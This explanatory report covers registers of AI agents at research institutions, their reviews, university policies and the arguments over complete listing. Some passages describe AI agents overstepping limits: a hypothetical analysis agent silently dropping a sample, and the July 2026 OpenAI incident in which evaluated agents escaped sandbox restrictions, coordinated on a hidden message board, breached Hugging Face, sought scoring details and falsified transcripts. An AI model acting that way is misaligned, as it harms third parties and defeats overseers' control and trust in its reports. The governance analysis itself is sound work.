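# Registers of AI agents in research institutions and the regular review of what the agents do

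## AI agents in research institutions, and what a register and a review are

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing actions and taking them with tools, without a person approving each step. Research institutions (universities, public laboratories, institutes, and companies that do research, including AI developers) now run agents that search the literature, analyse data, operate laboratory robots and process invoices. A register, also called an inventory, is an institution's list of its agents, with a record for each. Reviews are regular checks on how those agents work and whether their results are right. Both practices are older than AI agents, and several American university systems already ask for something close to a register, though what they ask for is mostly better suited to ordinary software than to agents.

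### How an agent works

Most of today's agents use a large language model, the same kind of program that powers a chatbot. A chatbot takes one message and returns one answer. Ahn (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, defines an agent by a loop in which it observes, chooses an action, uses a tool, receives feedback and updates its next step in pursuit of a goal. In many systems, the model only writes a structured request (a tool call). The program around it, called the harness, carries out the request and returns the result (the observation) to the model.

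Suppose a genomics laboratory runs an analysis agent on the university's computing cluster. A postdoc gives it a goal: find the genes whose activity differs between six treated and six untreated mice. The model drafts a plan to check the data, compare the groups and write up the list. Its first tool call runs a quality-control program on the twelve files, which returns the observation that sample 7, labelled "treated", looks just like the untreated samples. The agent could now look for a labelling mistake in the sample sheet, or stop and ask. Suppose it instead leaves out sample 7 without anyone's approval, reruns the comparison and reports 212 genes.

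A fixed script would have compared six mice with six and printed whatever came out. *Autonomous AI research agents in pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma immunology* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system in which an intermediate result can change which dataset it queries, which analysis it runs or which check it requires. A very long pipeline can therefore still be a script, and an agent may work on a narrow, tightly restricted task. By this test, a script with a built-in rule such as "drop any sample that scores below 0.8" is still a script, because a person chose the rule and both of its outcomes beforehand.

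The University of Kansas warned staff in a June 2026 advisory (University of Kansas' *AI Agents*) that a chatbot just gives a wrong answer, whereas an agent can act on its mistake by deleting files or changing grades, often before anyone can step in. The possible harm depends on what the agent is allowed to access or operate. Ahn compares a laboratory agent that proposes the next experimental condition with one that is allowed to buy reagents and operate equipment, and the word "agent" covers both.

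### The kinds now in use

Literature agents are probably the most familiar. *Research with AI Agents* (Lotz and Wenzel, 2026) describes using one to prepare the article itself. The agent searched the web and PubMed (the main index of biomedical papers), summarised its findings with verbatim quotations, and searched again for counterarguments to each section. It also produced some one-sided assessments and got some authors' names wrong. Lotz and Wenzel read every cited work themselves. Hypothesis agents go further and develop ideas. In the AI co-scientist, a system Ahn reviews, separate agents generate, criticise and rank them. In one test, the system proposed a mechanism of gene transfer in bacteria that matched experimental findings. Ahn warns against calling this an independent discovery, since people had defined the problem and interpreted the answer.

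The genomics agent belongs with the coding and analysis agents. A current product of this kind is Claude Science, which Anthropic released in beta on June 30, 2026. According to Campus Technology's *Anthropic, NVIDIA Move AI Agents Deeper into Scientific Workflows* (2026), it has a coordinating agent with access to more than 60 skills and connectors, and a researcher can run it on a laptop, on a remote machine, or through the login node of a high-performance computing cluster. The login node is the shared machine through which a whole campus submits its jobs.

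Some agents direct physical equipment. Ahn describes a preprint in which GPT-5 designed experiments in cell-free protein synthesis (making proteins in a test mixture, without living cells) and sent them to Ginkgo's cloud lab, a robotic laboratory that takes orders remotely. Robots ran each plate of samples, and the model used the measured yields to design the next round. Lotz and Wenzel caution that laboratory work can so far be only partly automated, so there are likely still few such agents.

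Administrative agents get less attention in the research literature, but they may well be numerous. BizClik Media's *University of Cincinnati Report*, a trade profile, says the university's staff and students have created over 100 agents on one platform, including some for automated invoice processing and chatbots for housing and parking. Some of the chatbots may only answer questions, so a stricter definition of "agent" might well give a smaller number.

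*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes two very large teams of agents inside AI companies. In August 2026 an Anthropic model coordinated about sixty sub-agents (agents that another agent starts and directs) on a problem about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. In September OpenAI ran about ten thousand agents for 88 hours and obtained a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under a smooth external force. Researchers outside such companies also use large teams. At Purdue University, Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of off-the-shelf coding agents a short statement of scope and an instruction not to stop. Within weeks the two researchers had notes, drafts and proofs that they estimate would take them months to review in full.

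### Entries and run records

An entry is the register's record of one agent. The genomics agent's entry might give its purpose (comparing gene activity in mouse tissue), the folders it may read, and its owner. The owner is the named person who answers for the agent, in this case the head of the laboratory. The entry might also give a risk tier, which the institution assigns according to how much harm a failure could do and which determines how closely people review the agent.

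A run record stores what the agent did on one occasion, including its inputs, tool calls, outputs and software versions. Claude Science, for instance, preserves the code, computing environment and message history behind each output. Run records are easy to confuse with register entries, but they accumulate much faster. After a year, the genomics agent would have one register entry and perhaps 900 run records. The exclusion of sample 7 would appear in one of those run records but not in the register.

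An unregistered agent is one that is in use but has no entry. Completeness is the share of agents in scope that have an entry, so a university with 200 such agents and entries for 150 of them has a completeness of 75%. The total is hard to count because it includes agents that nobody in the central office has heard of. An agent leaves the register when the institution retires it, which means stopping it, revoking its access and closing its entry while keeping the records. Deleting the entry of an agent with 900 run records would leave those records with no owner.

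### Monitoring, review and audit

Once an agent is in the register, it can undergo four kinds of check. The genomics agent could pass any three of them and still fail the fourth.

*Monitoring* is continuous observation while agents run, usually by software. It would raise an alarm if the agent tried to open a folder of patient genomes at three in the morning. It would probably not flag the exclusion of sample 7, because leaving out a file is an ordinary command.

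In an *output review*, a colleague checks whether the results are correct and properly obtained. The colleague opens the run record, sees that sample 7 was excluded, puts it back and finds that the list shrinks from 212 genes to 90. Even if the list had stayed about the same, the results would not count as properly obtained if the write-up hid the exclusion.

Suppose next that a collaborator sends human tumour samples in the spring, and somebody gives the agent access to them. The analyses are sound, and the monitoring software raises no alert because the access is authorised. But the agent's register entry still lists "mouse tissue", and nobody has asked whether the agent should handle patient data. A *workflow review* is meant to catch this. It is a periodic or triggered check of whether an agent's purpose, permissions and behaviour still match its entry.

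An *audit* is a review by someone independent of the owner, against stated criteria. It can cover the same material as a workflow review or an output review. The independence matters because, if the head of the laboratory has been signing off the agent's reviews without opening any run records, only an outsider is likely to find out.

Universities don't yet separate these consistently. The University of West Georgia's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Usage* (2026) has one review covering both the accuracy of inventory entries and the performance of the tools, so the same reviewers do two different jobs. Georgia Tech's draft *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Administrative and Employment Contexts Policy* (2026) comes closer to the distinctions above. It requires staff to verify outputs before relying on them, requires continuous monitoring of all autonomous systems "to prevent drift from their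 intended purpose", and bases the extent of the internal auditors' involvement on the assessed risk. The second requirement still mixes monitoring with workflow review. Software can detect drift only if somebody has written down the intended purpose and keeps it current.

### Where registers come from

The oldest forerunner of these registers is the IT department's asset list, which records what the organisation owns and who has to patch it. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1964*, a 2025 measure, added AI systems to one such list, an inventory in which state agencies already reported servers, mainframes and cloud services.

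In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, two US bank regulators, advised banks to keep an inventory of the quantitative models behind decisions such as pricing loans, including those in development or recently retired. The regulators also wanted people other than the developers to test the models, because a model with no software faults can still lose money if its assumptions are wrong.

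Governments then began listing their own uses of AI. A 2023 Texas law required state agencies to list the automated decision systems they were using, developing or procuring, Industry Insider reported in *State Agencies Due to Submit AI Inventories*. The Georgia Technology Authority directs that agencies "shall maintain and report" a current inventory of generative AI systems, including pilots. It merges these inventories into a statewide catalogue. US federal agencies also publish inventories of their AI uses.

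Depending on the tradition, each entry in a register describes a piece of equipment, a model or a use. An agent fits none of these categories neatly. The genomics agent might switch between two models in one afternoon, serve three projects, and start a sub-agent that exists for twenty minutes. The older registers still provide the best available evidence on many points, but they cover things that change less than agents do.

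### Who already asks for one

The broadest request, which is also among the weakest, is in Texas A&M University System's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page of guidance for the system's member universities and agencies. Members "should inventory, identify, track and control all systems" with AI or AI-like capabilities, which would certainly include the genomics agent. But this is advice, the guidance is under revision, and the system's December 2024 regulation prevails where the two conflict. Texas A&M University System's *Artificial Intelligence in Research* (2026), a separate set of rules for researchers, makes them responsible for verifying AI outputs but does not require an inventory. One member has gone further on its own initiative. Texas A&M Forest Service's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires a named manager to keep a documented list of the owners of AI systems and the custodian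 for each.

At the University System of Georgia, Watson's (2024) *Artificial Intelligence Guidelines*, a companion to the system's IT handbook, similarly includes among its eight principles "a current inventory of all AI components and tools" giving their type, purpose and benefit to the organisation. In the handbook for academic affairs, the system's *Artificial Intelligence in Academic Contexts* (2025) lists the inventory last under "Suggestions for Development". The system's board requires each institution to have policies, procedures or guidance on AI, but neither document obliges a campus to keep an inventory.

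Binding rules appear at lower levels, such as university systems, usually with a narrower scope. Texas State University System's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management Policy* (2026) requires each institution to designate an AI Risk Officer, who is responsible for a process "to identify and inventory all implementations" of heightened scrutiny systems. University of Houston System's *Artificial Intelligence Acceptable Use* (2026), a draft based on the same chapter of state code, describes these systems as AI that makes or materially supports consequential decisions about people, for example on employment or academic standing. The genomics agent would not need an entry because it makes no decisions about people's jobs or grades.

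Georgia Tech has the strictest register rule in the group. Under its interim policy of June 2026, staff "must not independently purchase, expense, or deploy an unapproved AI Tool" until reviewers have evaluated it and added it to an AI register, and the Institute must review its registers at least annually. A companion draft, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Academic and Research Contexts Policy* (2026), exempts students using their own tools and data. A larger gap is that Georgia Tech's draft *AI Tool Approval Standard* (2026), which governs how tools get onto the register, applies only to tools that people operate. Systems that execute multi-step workflows with little or no human oversight fall under separate automation standards, so the register rule may not apply to the genomics agent.

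A list of what people may use also differs from a list of what they are running. Georgia Tech's registers list what people may use. If forty laboratories each build an agent on the same approved product, with different data and permissions, such a list needs only one entry, while a register of agents needs forty. Stanford University has a framework that provides for registering and classifying AI systems.

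Georgia College & State University's draft *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) comes closest to a list of actual use. Under the draft, the IT department would inventory AI systems every semester, whether they are free or purchased and on or off the university's network. Research is expressly included. Some of the information would come from a compulsory form on which faculty and administrative staff name the AI software that they or their students use "within each course". A genomics laboratory that teaches no courses could therefore complete the form truthfully without listing its agent.

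## The argument for a complete register, and the objections to it

The case for listing every agent, and not just those that happen to come to the IT office's attention, runs like this:

1. The institution answers for what its agents do.
2. It cannot restrict, correct, stop or investigate an agent it does not know about.
3. Agents go on running after the people who started them have stopped paying attention.
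4. The agents it does not know about are likely to be among the riskier ones.
5. So a partial list leaves out the agents that matter most.

Most of this is based on reasoning rather than evidence. There is some rough evidence that agents keep running after their users stop paying attention to them. There is very little on whether unknown agents are riskier than known ones, and the case for making the register complete depends largely on that.

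### Who answers for an agent

If the genomics agent drops sample 7 and the laboratory publishes its 212 genes, the journal will write to the authors and perhaps to the university. Someone should answer for the error. This is a rule about responsibility, so no experiment could confirm it, but it can fail in practice. *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research* (Hosseini, Murad and Resnik, 2026) explains that nobody can hold a machine accountable, because it has no moral agency. The researcher who relied on it may not be fully responsible either, if she had too little training, did not know the agent's limits, or could not check a result because it was too complicated. The paper calls it a responsibility gap when nobody is fully responsible for an error. Its remedies include identifying the individuals responsible for particular AI systems, and perhaps giving one member of a research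 team the role of "AI guarantor".

A register is an obvious place to keep those names, but naming someone doesn't make her able to check the agent's work. If the head of the laboratory cannot follow the agent's analysis, then by the same reasoning she is not fully responsible for it, and an entry naming her as owner only hides that. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly about AI developers, makes a similar point about records of decisions. A record obliges somebody to explain what happened, but "the name is decoration" unless the explanation can lead to something, such as a correction or a sanction.

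The institution usually has to answer for what its agents do. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026 (an incident described below), no person directed the individual steps, but OpenAI still had to notify the other company and explain itself in public.

### Acting on an agent nobody has listed

As written, the second premise is too strong, since institutions can act on agents they know nothing about. The University of Arizona's *Agentic AI*, a policy for its supercomputers, lets staff terminate any agent, process or session that seems likely to endanger the system. To do this, staff only need to see the process. On July 5 OpenAI revoked its agents' credentials for a shared software service before the people leading the response understood what the agents were using it for.

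Without a good register, an institution cannot limit its response to the agents affected by a problem. Suppose a supplier announces that one version of its model mixes up sample labels. A university could use its register to look up which agents use that version and write to their owners, perhaps eleven people. If it had no such register, it could block the model for everybody, or email all staff and hope that the affected owners respond.

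Investigation has the same problem. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that after OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three cases, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic could do this because it had kept the run records and knew where they were. An agent on a postdoc's laptop may leave no records that the university can search. So the premise holds in a weaker form: an institution that does not know about an agent has only blunt tools, because selecting an agent requires knowing about it.

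### Agents that outlast attention

Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an agent as "a one-time instruction that keeps running". A schedule or event triggers it, and it acts on whatever new information it finds. It keeps the instruction but not the reason for it. Suppose the postdoc tells the genomics agent to reanalyse everything in a shared folder each Sunday night, then leaves in June. When files arrive from a different project, the agent analyses them too, using the postdoc's old access, and continues for as long as the account stays open. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this with a power of attorney, which hands over control only in writing, to a named person, within limits, and lets the giver take it back. They argue that control handed to an agent today has none of these features.

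The numerical evidence is weak. The paper cites a 2026 survey in which 82% of organisations had found unapproved agents on their systems, while only a fifth had a set way to retire agents. A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, and Rosenbacke and colleagues themselves call it rough. In the 82% figure, an organisation that found one unapproved agent counts the same as one that found five hundred, and the figure doesn't show how long the agents had been running.

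A more direct case involves OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in early 2026 that people install on their own machines and connect to their email, files and other accounts. OECD's *AI Agent 'OpenClaw' Causes Academic Fraud and Financial Loss Amid Security Concerns* (2026) reports that users in China got unexpectedly high bills because the agent ran continuously. The report is a machine-written summary of press reports and gives neither the number of users nor the amount of money involved. Still, this is the failure that the premise predicts, and people noticed it through their bills.

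The premise that agents keep running after people stop paying attention holds for scheduled and triggered agents, but not for a literature agent that runs when a researcher calls it and stops when it has an answer. The output of such an agent can still go unreviewed; the two Purdue researchers mentioned earlier had months of their agents' work left to review. Nobody seems to have counted what share of a research institution's agents are scheduled or triggered.

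A university could also get part of the benefit without a register, by making every agent's credentials lapse after six months unless someone renews them. Rosenbacke and colleagues want such an expiry date in each agent's record. But someone would still have to know which credentials belong to agents, and an agent running under a postdoc's login would look like the postdoc.

### Whether the unknown agents are riskier

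People leave some agents off the register because they expect a refusal. Those agents also miss any security check that comes with approval, so they are riskier than average. But people also don't bother to register agents that seem trivial, such as one that tidies up references, and these are less risky than average.

The share of high-risk agents missing from an incomplete register depends heavily on which effect is larger. Suppose the university with 200 agents has registered 150 of them, and 10% of those, or 15, are high-risk. If 30% of the 50 unregistered agents are also high-risk, that is another 15, and a register that is 75% complete omits half of the agents the university most needs to know about. If only 2% of the unregistered agents are high-risk, the register omits one of 16. These percentages are invented, and real ones would probably vary between campuses.

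The limited evidence comes mainly from OpenClaw and leans towards the pessimistic case. The University of Chinese Academy of Sciences warned its users in a security checklist, *关于OpenClaw等开源AI智能体网络安全风险排查*, that the software by default required no authentication at its gateway and stored the keys to paid AI services in plain text. Shanghai Jianqiao University's *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示* puts the number of copies exposed to the public internet at more than 340,000 worldwide. The news site Claw Times, citing a security firm, gives a little over 18,000, so neither figure can be relied on. But many people were installing an agent with wide access and weak default settings, and at least some did so on university machines before the university had a policy on it. The University of Helsinki (2026) found copies on computers it manages centrally.

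However, Helsinki had no reports of damage from those copies, and probably the most serious agent incident of the year at a research institution involved agents that the institution had launched itself. Settling the matter would require comparing how often registered and unregistered agents cause harm at the same institution, and no one seems to have done this.

A complete list is worth having even if the unknown agents are no riskier than the others, because when nearly every agent is listed, a missing entry is itself a warning. Suppose one hostile agent gets into the same university. If the list is 75% complete, that agent is one of 51 without an entry, and a security officer who finds it will reasonably assume that some laboratory forgot to submit the form. If the list is 98% complete, it is one of five, and the officer has good reason to phone and check.

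### What a list could have changed in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its models, including an internal research model it did not plan to release. The agents were supposed to work without access to the internet or to each other. They got around both restrictions, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

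Wijk and Cotra of METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI's premises for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of these agents took part in the attack. The agents seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the test was scored. About 7% of the transcripts examined contained passages that the agents had successfully falsified, all on a small scale.

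OpenAI knew it was running these agents because it had launched them. A complete register would have listed them, and the break-in could still have happened in the same way.

The warnings before the attack also show that identifying the agents was not the main difficulty. On June 27, according to OpenAI's technical report, a security tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to the right evaluation and found that agents were using a shared service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A different team had noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access as early as late May. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that the leaders who handled a related outage on July 5 did not recognize the significance of this. Evaluations resumed on July 7, and the attack on Hugging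 Face was under way within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs".

A good register entry might have helped. If it had named the agents' owner and recorded that they had no internet access and no permission to communicate with each other, the June responders could have checked the traffic against it and called the owner. If the team that noticed the problem in May had attached a note to the same entry, the July responders might have read it. This is conjecture, and it assumes that people under pressure open the register. An ordinary incident-tracking system, properly used, could have done the same.

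The case for a register is stronger when agents have to be stopped. On July 19 an alert came in at about noon, and responders began shutting down the runs about five and a half hours later. OpenAI is now developing tools to identify and halt evaluations across the company by workload, agent type or task. Such tools need a current index of what is running and of what type it is, which amounts to a register. Responders also need to be able to tell agents apart. Many of the agents in the incident shared one set of credentials for the service they misused, and a register entry is of little use if the logs can't connect an action to it.

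OpenAI puts more weight on monitoring. It estimates that the system it has since deployed, which examines the models' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is the company's own estimate, made in hindsight, but it fits the sequence of events. The incident gives some support to a register as a tool for responders, but it doesn't support the idea that the danger comes mainly from agents nobody knows about.

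### The work it makes for researchers

Researchers already fill in a lot of forms, and agents are easy to create and quick to change. The closest evidence on this concerns computers and comes from *Report on Secure Computing Standards and Academic Freedom* (Brown, Brown and colleagues, 2025), written for a faculty working group that was examining the mandatory campus security standard at the University of Colorado Boulder. The report notes that the engineering centre alone has thousands of robots, 3D printers, microscopes and other instruments with small computers inside, and that researchers constantly add, remove and rebuild them. On a first reading, the standard seemed to require a separate risk form for each instrument that did not comply.

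The burden of registering agents depends almost entirely on what counts as one agent. Suppose an entry takes 15 minutes to write. The university with 200 agents would spend a modest 50 hours across the whole campus. The ten thousand agents that OpenAI ran on the Navier–Stokes problem would require 2,500 hours, for a run that lasted 88 hours. That would be hard to justify, so a workable register has to let one entry cover a whole team of sub-agents, or have the launching software write the entries. Writing the entries is also the smaller part of the work, because the agents have to be reviewed every year.

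A register also raises a fairness problem, because the laboratory does the work while the security office gets most of the benefit. Researchers would have more reason to cooperate if registering an agent got them something they wanted, such as a cluster account for the agent.

### Academic freedom and distrust of central lists

Brown and colleagues raise a much more serious objection than paperwork. The Colorado standard required software that lets administrators control computers remotely, and other software that continuously records the websites people visit, their searches, the files they open and the programs they run. These records go to outside security companies. Brown and colleagues compare them with library records, because both show what a scholar is reading and how she found it, but argue that the software's records are more invasive and have less legal protection.

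To show who might want such records, the report cites the congressional committee that for decades used lists and accusations against professors, the more recent subpoenas against researchers who study disinformation, and the 160 names of faculty, staff and students that the University of California, Berkeley gave the federal government in 2025. It concludes that a university should collect and keep only the records that the law or its direct business requires, because outsiders or the university's own leadership can use any others as leverage. Exceptions to the standard needed approval from the provost and the chief operating officer, which the group calls "a permission slip to conduct scholarship".

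The distrust goes beyond Colorado. The faculty senate's Executive Council at UC Riverside (2025) asked the university to suspend three required security tools, calling them serious breaches of public trust. Brown and colleagues count more than 1,500 signatures on an open letter about similar software across the University of California.

None of this was about agents, and most of it was about surveillance software. One of the Colorado standard's seven requirements was a central inventory of hardware and software, but the working group's specific worry about it was the overhead for research groups that run hundreds of constantly changing machines. A register entry that gives an owner, a purpose and a set of permissions reveals far less than a log of every page a professor has read.

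A register can still reveal too much. An entry reading "collects posts from disinformation networks", beside a named professor, is the kind of list the report warns about. A university can reduce the danger by accepting a vaguer statement of purpose ("analysis of public social media data") and by limiting who may see the register. It can also ask researchers to notify it of an agent without making them wait for permission. The permission-slip complaint would apply to a rule like Georgia Tech's, which forbids staff to deploy a tool before reviewers approve it, but it is much weaker against a duty to notify. A central store of run records, covering everything that every agent had read and done, would come close to the surveillance that the Colorado faculty describe, and the objection to it seems right.

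A university that ignores the complaint may also end up with a less complete register. Brown and colleagues report, without giving numbers, that some faculty bought computers with their own money to escape the standard, and that law professors, who worry about clients' confidentiality, often felt compelled to do their scholarly and legal work only on private laptops. If a register has the same effect, the agents missing from it will include those working with the most sensitive material, and the register itself will have made the premise that unknown agents are riskier true.

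### A target for attackers

An intruder could learn from a complete register which agents can read patient data, which can spend money, and whom to impersonate to instruct them. Brown and colleagues raise the same concern about security software, whose administrative consoles attackers already target. The July incident also supports this concern. OpenAI had set up one shared service to give its agents controlled access to software, and the agents turned it into their main route to the internet.

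Design can reduce the risk that a register will help attackers. The register need not contain passwords or keys, and no agent should be able to edit it. Attackers can also find many agents without a register, since anyone can scan the internet for exposed copies of OpenClaw. A university without a register may therefore know less about its own agents than an outsider does. Some risk remains, and a university that cannot protect a list of its agents' permissions would do better to keep the permissions outside the register.

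### Listing only the high-risk agents

One objection to a complete register is that institutions could instead list only the dangerous agents. The Texas State University System does something like this by asking for an inventory of systems that make or support consequential decisions about people. A list of 30 agents that somebody reads is more useful than an out-of-date list of 2,000. The shorter list would also have included the agents in the July incident, since any sensible scheme would put a test of hacking ability in the top risk tier.

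If low-risk agents need no entry, the owner is the only person who ever assesses whether an agent is low-risk. Risk can also change. The genomics agent posed little risk while it handled mouse tissue, but became riskier when a collaborator's human tumour samples arrived. Without an entry, nothing would prompt anyone to reassess it.

A compromise is to require a short entry for every agent and a full entry only for agents in the higher tiers. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for little more than an owner, a one-line purpose, permissions no wider than that purpose needs, and an expiry date. Such entries take a few minutes each to write and preserve most of the benefits of a complete register.

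### Banning agents instead

Several universities have instead banned some agents. The University of Helsinki, for example, prohibited OpenClaw on its centrally managed devices from May 7, 2026. The ban also covers similar personal agent platforms such as IronClaw and ZeroClaw, because an open-source project can reappear under another name. AI researchers can apply to a dean for permission. If they get it, they must run the agent in an isolated environment, with accounts created for the purpose, and on data either entirely open or synthetic.

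Colorado State University also banned OpenClaw from the devices it owns or manages, Claw Times reports. It told people who had already installed the software to revoke its access and check their sent mail, cloud storage and calendars for anything unexpected. A researcher who considers OpenClaw essential can request an exception by documenting the research purpose, the sensitivity of the data, the proposed safeguards and the intended duration. Any application form would also name an owner, so each request would contain nearly everything in a register entry, and the university would still be keeping a short register.

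The Chinese restrictions of March 2026 also needed lists. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reports that government agencies and state-owned companies were warned not to install OpenClaw on office devices, and that several were told to report existing copies to their superiors. University rules varied more than the headlines suggested. AcademicJobs' *Multiple Chinese Universities Issue Urgent Bans on OpenClaw AI Agent*, an article on a recruitment site, counts over a dozen notices between March 9 and 12. By its account, Zhuhai College of Science and Technology banned the software and scanned for violations, while Jiangsu Normal University asked users to run it on isolated machines and Wuhan University of Science and Technology required prior approval.

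The documents that universities posted themselves are mostly milder. The notices from UCAS and Shanghai Jianqiao University explain how to use the software more safely. The Chinese University of Hong Kong's *Beware of Agentic AI Security Risks* is stricter and tells users not to install the software on machines connected to the campus network. Peking University's *网信工作动态* (2026), a bulletin on the university's digital work, lists two events that same month on using OpenClaw.

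A ban on one product mostly changes where people run it. In *What Does an OpenClaw Strategy Look Like for Higher Education?*, written at Imperial College London, Cowell (2026) argues that outright bans push people towards variants that are less governed and harder to monitor. This is a prediction, but it seems reasonable given that the Colorado professors bought their own computers. The bans at Helsinki and Colorado State apply to managed devices, so people would probably run the agent on personal laptops instead, and the university would then know even less about it.

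Arizona's policy is harder to answer because it governs the university's supercomputers rather than a particular product. An agent may not submit jobs or execute commands on them unless the user has explicitly approved the actions. The policy prohibits unattended agents and the autonomous starting of sub-agents, but allows coding assistants that work under supervision. One reason for the policy is that people may find it difficult to reconstruct what an agent did after something goes wrong. Administrators control the machines and can end a session at once, so a ban there has a better chance of holding than a ban on software that anyone can install at home. If everyone obeyed, those machines would have no agents, in the sense used here, to register.

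Under this rule, the genomics agent would have to stop and wait for the postdoc before every job, even at two in the morning, which removes much of the reason for having it. That may be acceptable on a machine that a whole campus shares, but the rule would not cover agents that read email, process invoices or run on a laboratory's own server. The university would also still have to find out whether anyone was breaking the rule.

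## Deciding which agents need an entry

A university can't say how complete its register is until it has decided which agents are in scope and what counts as one agent. In the earlier example of forty laboratories that each build an agent on one approved product, suppose that thirty tell the university and run their agents once a week, while the other ten run theirs every night. The register is 100% complete if the university counts products, and 75% complete if it counts the laboratories' agents. If it counts runs, the register is 30% complete, because the registered agents account for 30 of the week's 100 runs.

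The number of entries in a register also depends on which uses it covers. NASA's public list of AI uses grew from 18 entries in 2024 to 425 in 2025. The agency attributed the increase to reporting research uses it had previously left out, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

### Five possible tests

An autonomy test checks whether a system meets the definition of an agent. A register needs such a test to keep out chatbots and scripts, but autonomy is a poor guide to harm. An agent that tidies references overnight passes the test as easily as one that runs a laboratory robot.

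A test based on access to sensitive data would cover the genomics agent once the human tumour samples arrived, but not an agent that reads only public catalogues and orders reagents. A test based on the ability to act would cover the reagent-ordering agent. However, if "acting" means changing files or spending money, this test would not cover a read-only literature agent, which can still leak an unpublished result by typing it into a web search.

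An institution could also decide by who is affected, as the Texas State University System does with its inventory of systems that support decisions about people. The genomics agent would not need an entry under this rule, although a wrong list of genes could mislead every laboratory that builds on it. An institution could instead list only agents that persist for some minimum time. That would save paperwork but miss short-lived agents, which can still delete a folder in seconds.

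These tests work better together. Autonomy can determine whether something is an agent, and access to data or the ability to act can determine whether the institution has enough at stake to list it. An agent's effect on people is more useful for setting its risk tier than for deciding whether to list it. Persistence matters mostly for deciding whether two runs belong to the same entry.

### Stanford's framework

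Stanford University's *AI Security Framework (AISF)* relies mainly on the data test. It covers AI systems that use administrative data at any level of risk, including student records, staff information and research finances. A system that uses other data, including research data, is covered only if Stanford classes the data as high-risk or they include protected health information. An agent that reads the staff directory is therefore covered. The genomics agent is probably not covered while it handles mouse tissue, but almost certainly is once it handles patients' tumours.

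This scope makes sense for a security office, whose main concern is leaked or misused data. The framework expressly leaves research design and methodology to other bodies. A university that also wants its register to support checks on results would need a wider scope. The exclusion of sample 7, for example, was a scientific failure that exposed no sensitive data.

Stanford calls the framework "not a policy or a mandate", but much of the text reads like one. People "must" classify systems in scope before deploying them, and anyone who certifies a system inaccurately is subject to the university's ordinary disciplinary standards. For most low- and moderate-risk systems, the person responsible can deploy as soon as they complete a checklist. High-risk systems, and outside products that Stanford has not approved, also need an assessment by the privacy and security offices.

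The framework also sorts agents into three categories:

| Category | Acts for | Credentials | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | One person | That person's own account | The person who deploys it |
| Internal workflow | A department, function or service | A service or departmental account | The service or business owner |
| External-facing | Stanford, in dealings with outsiders | A system account | The service or business owner, or the organisation's leader |

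The genomics agent would be an individual agent while only the postdoc used it, and probably an internal workflow agent once the whole laboratory shared it.

When agents call other agents, the whole chain takes the highest category in it. Suppose an agent that sorts a dean's email asks the university's public admissions agent for a deadline. Stanford would treat the combination as external-facing and require a documented threat model and a notice telling outsiders that they are dealing with AI. That seems heavy for one question about a deadline, but it prevents anyone from avoiding the controls on a public-facing agent by putting a personal agent in front of it.

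The rule has a gap because a category describes whom an agent serves, not everything it can do. Suppose one agent can read patient genomes but cannot send anything, and another can send email but cannot read patient data. Together they can email patient genomes. The highest category in the chain doesn't reflect this, so an entry for a group of agents should list the combined permissions of its members.

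The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI come closer to covering combinations. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, one of the principles for classifying systems extends to agents that coordinate linked actions, if those actions serve a high-risk purpose.

### An index of products and an inventory of uses

The most precise criteria for what counts as an agent come from Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a public catalogue of agent products. A system has to meet four conditions:

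1. It can do most of a task independently, though it may still need a person for critical decisions.
2. It can pursue a high-level goal, which in practice means reliably making at least three tool calls on its own.
3. It can choose its tools and has write access to a computer.
4. It can handle vague instructions and adapt to new tasks.

The genomics agent meets the first three conditions and might fail the fourth, because it does one kind of analysis. It would certainly fail the further conditions, which require an agent to be publicly available and general-purpose, and either to attract substantial public interest or to come from a major developer. These further conditions cut 95 candidates to 30. They suit a catalogue of influential products but would exclude nearly everything a laboratory builds for itself.

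The threshold of three tool calls is still attractive because a reviewer can check it, but it shouldn't be the only test. A system limited to two calls could read a patient's file and then email it to someone.

US federal agencies count uses of AI instead of products. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting*, from the White House Office of Management and Budget, defines a use case as a specific scenario in which AI advances an agency's work, improves its decisions or benefits the public. An agent that serves three projects might therefore have three entries, and ten agents doing the same job might share one.

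The guidance lets agencies report twenty common uses collectively, including transcribing meetings, sorting email, booking travel accommodation and "generating code". An agency reports a use once, even if many of its offices share it. It must individually report other uses and any use it considers high-impact. The rules cover AI embedded in other software, and agencies that are unsure should "err on the side of inclusion".

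A university could use the collective line to cover thousands of copies of a meeting transcriber with one entry. But OMB's list describes tasks, and "generating code" could mean a tool that suggests the next line of code or an agent that writes and runs programs on a cluster all night. A university should use the collective line only for agents that have the same permissions as well as the same task.

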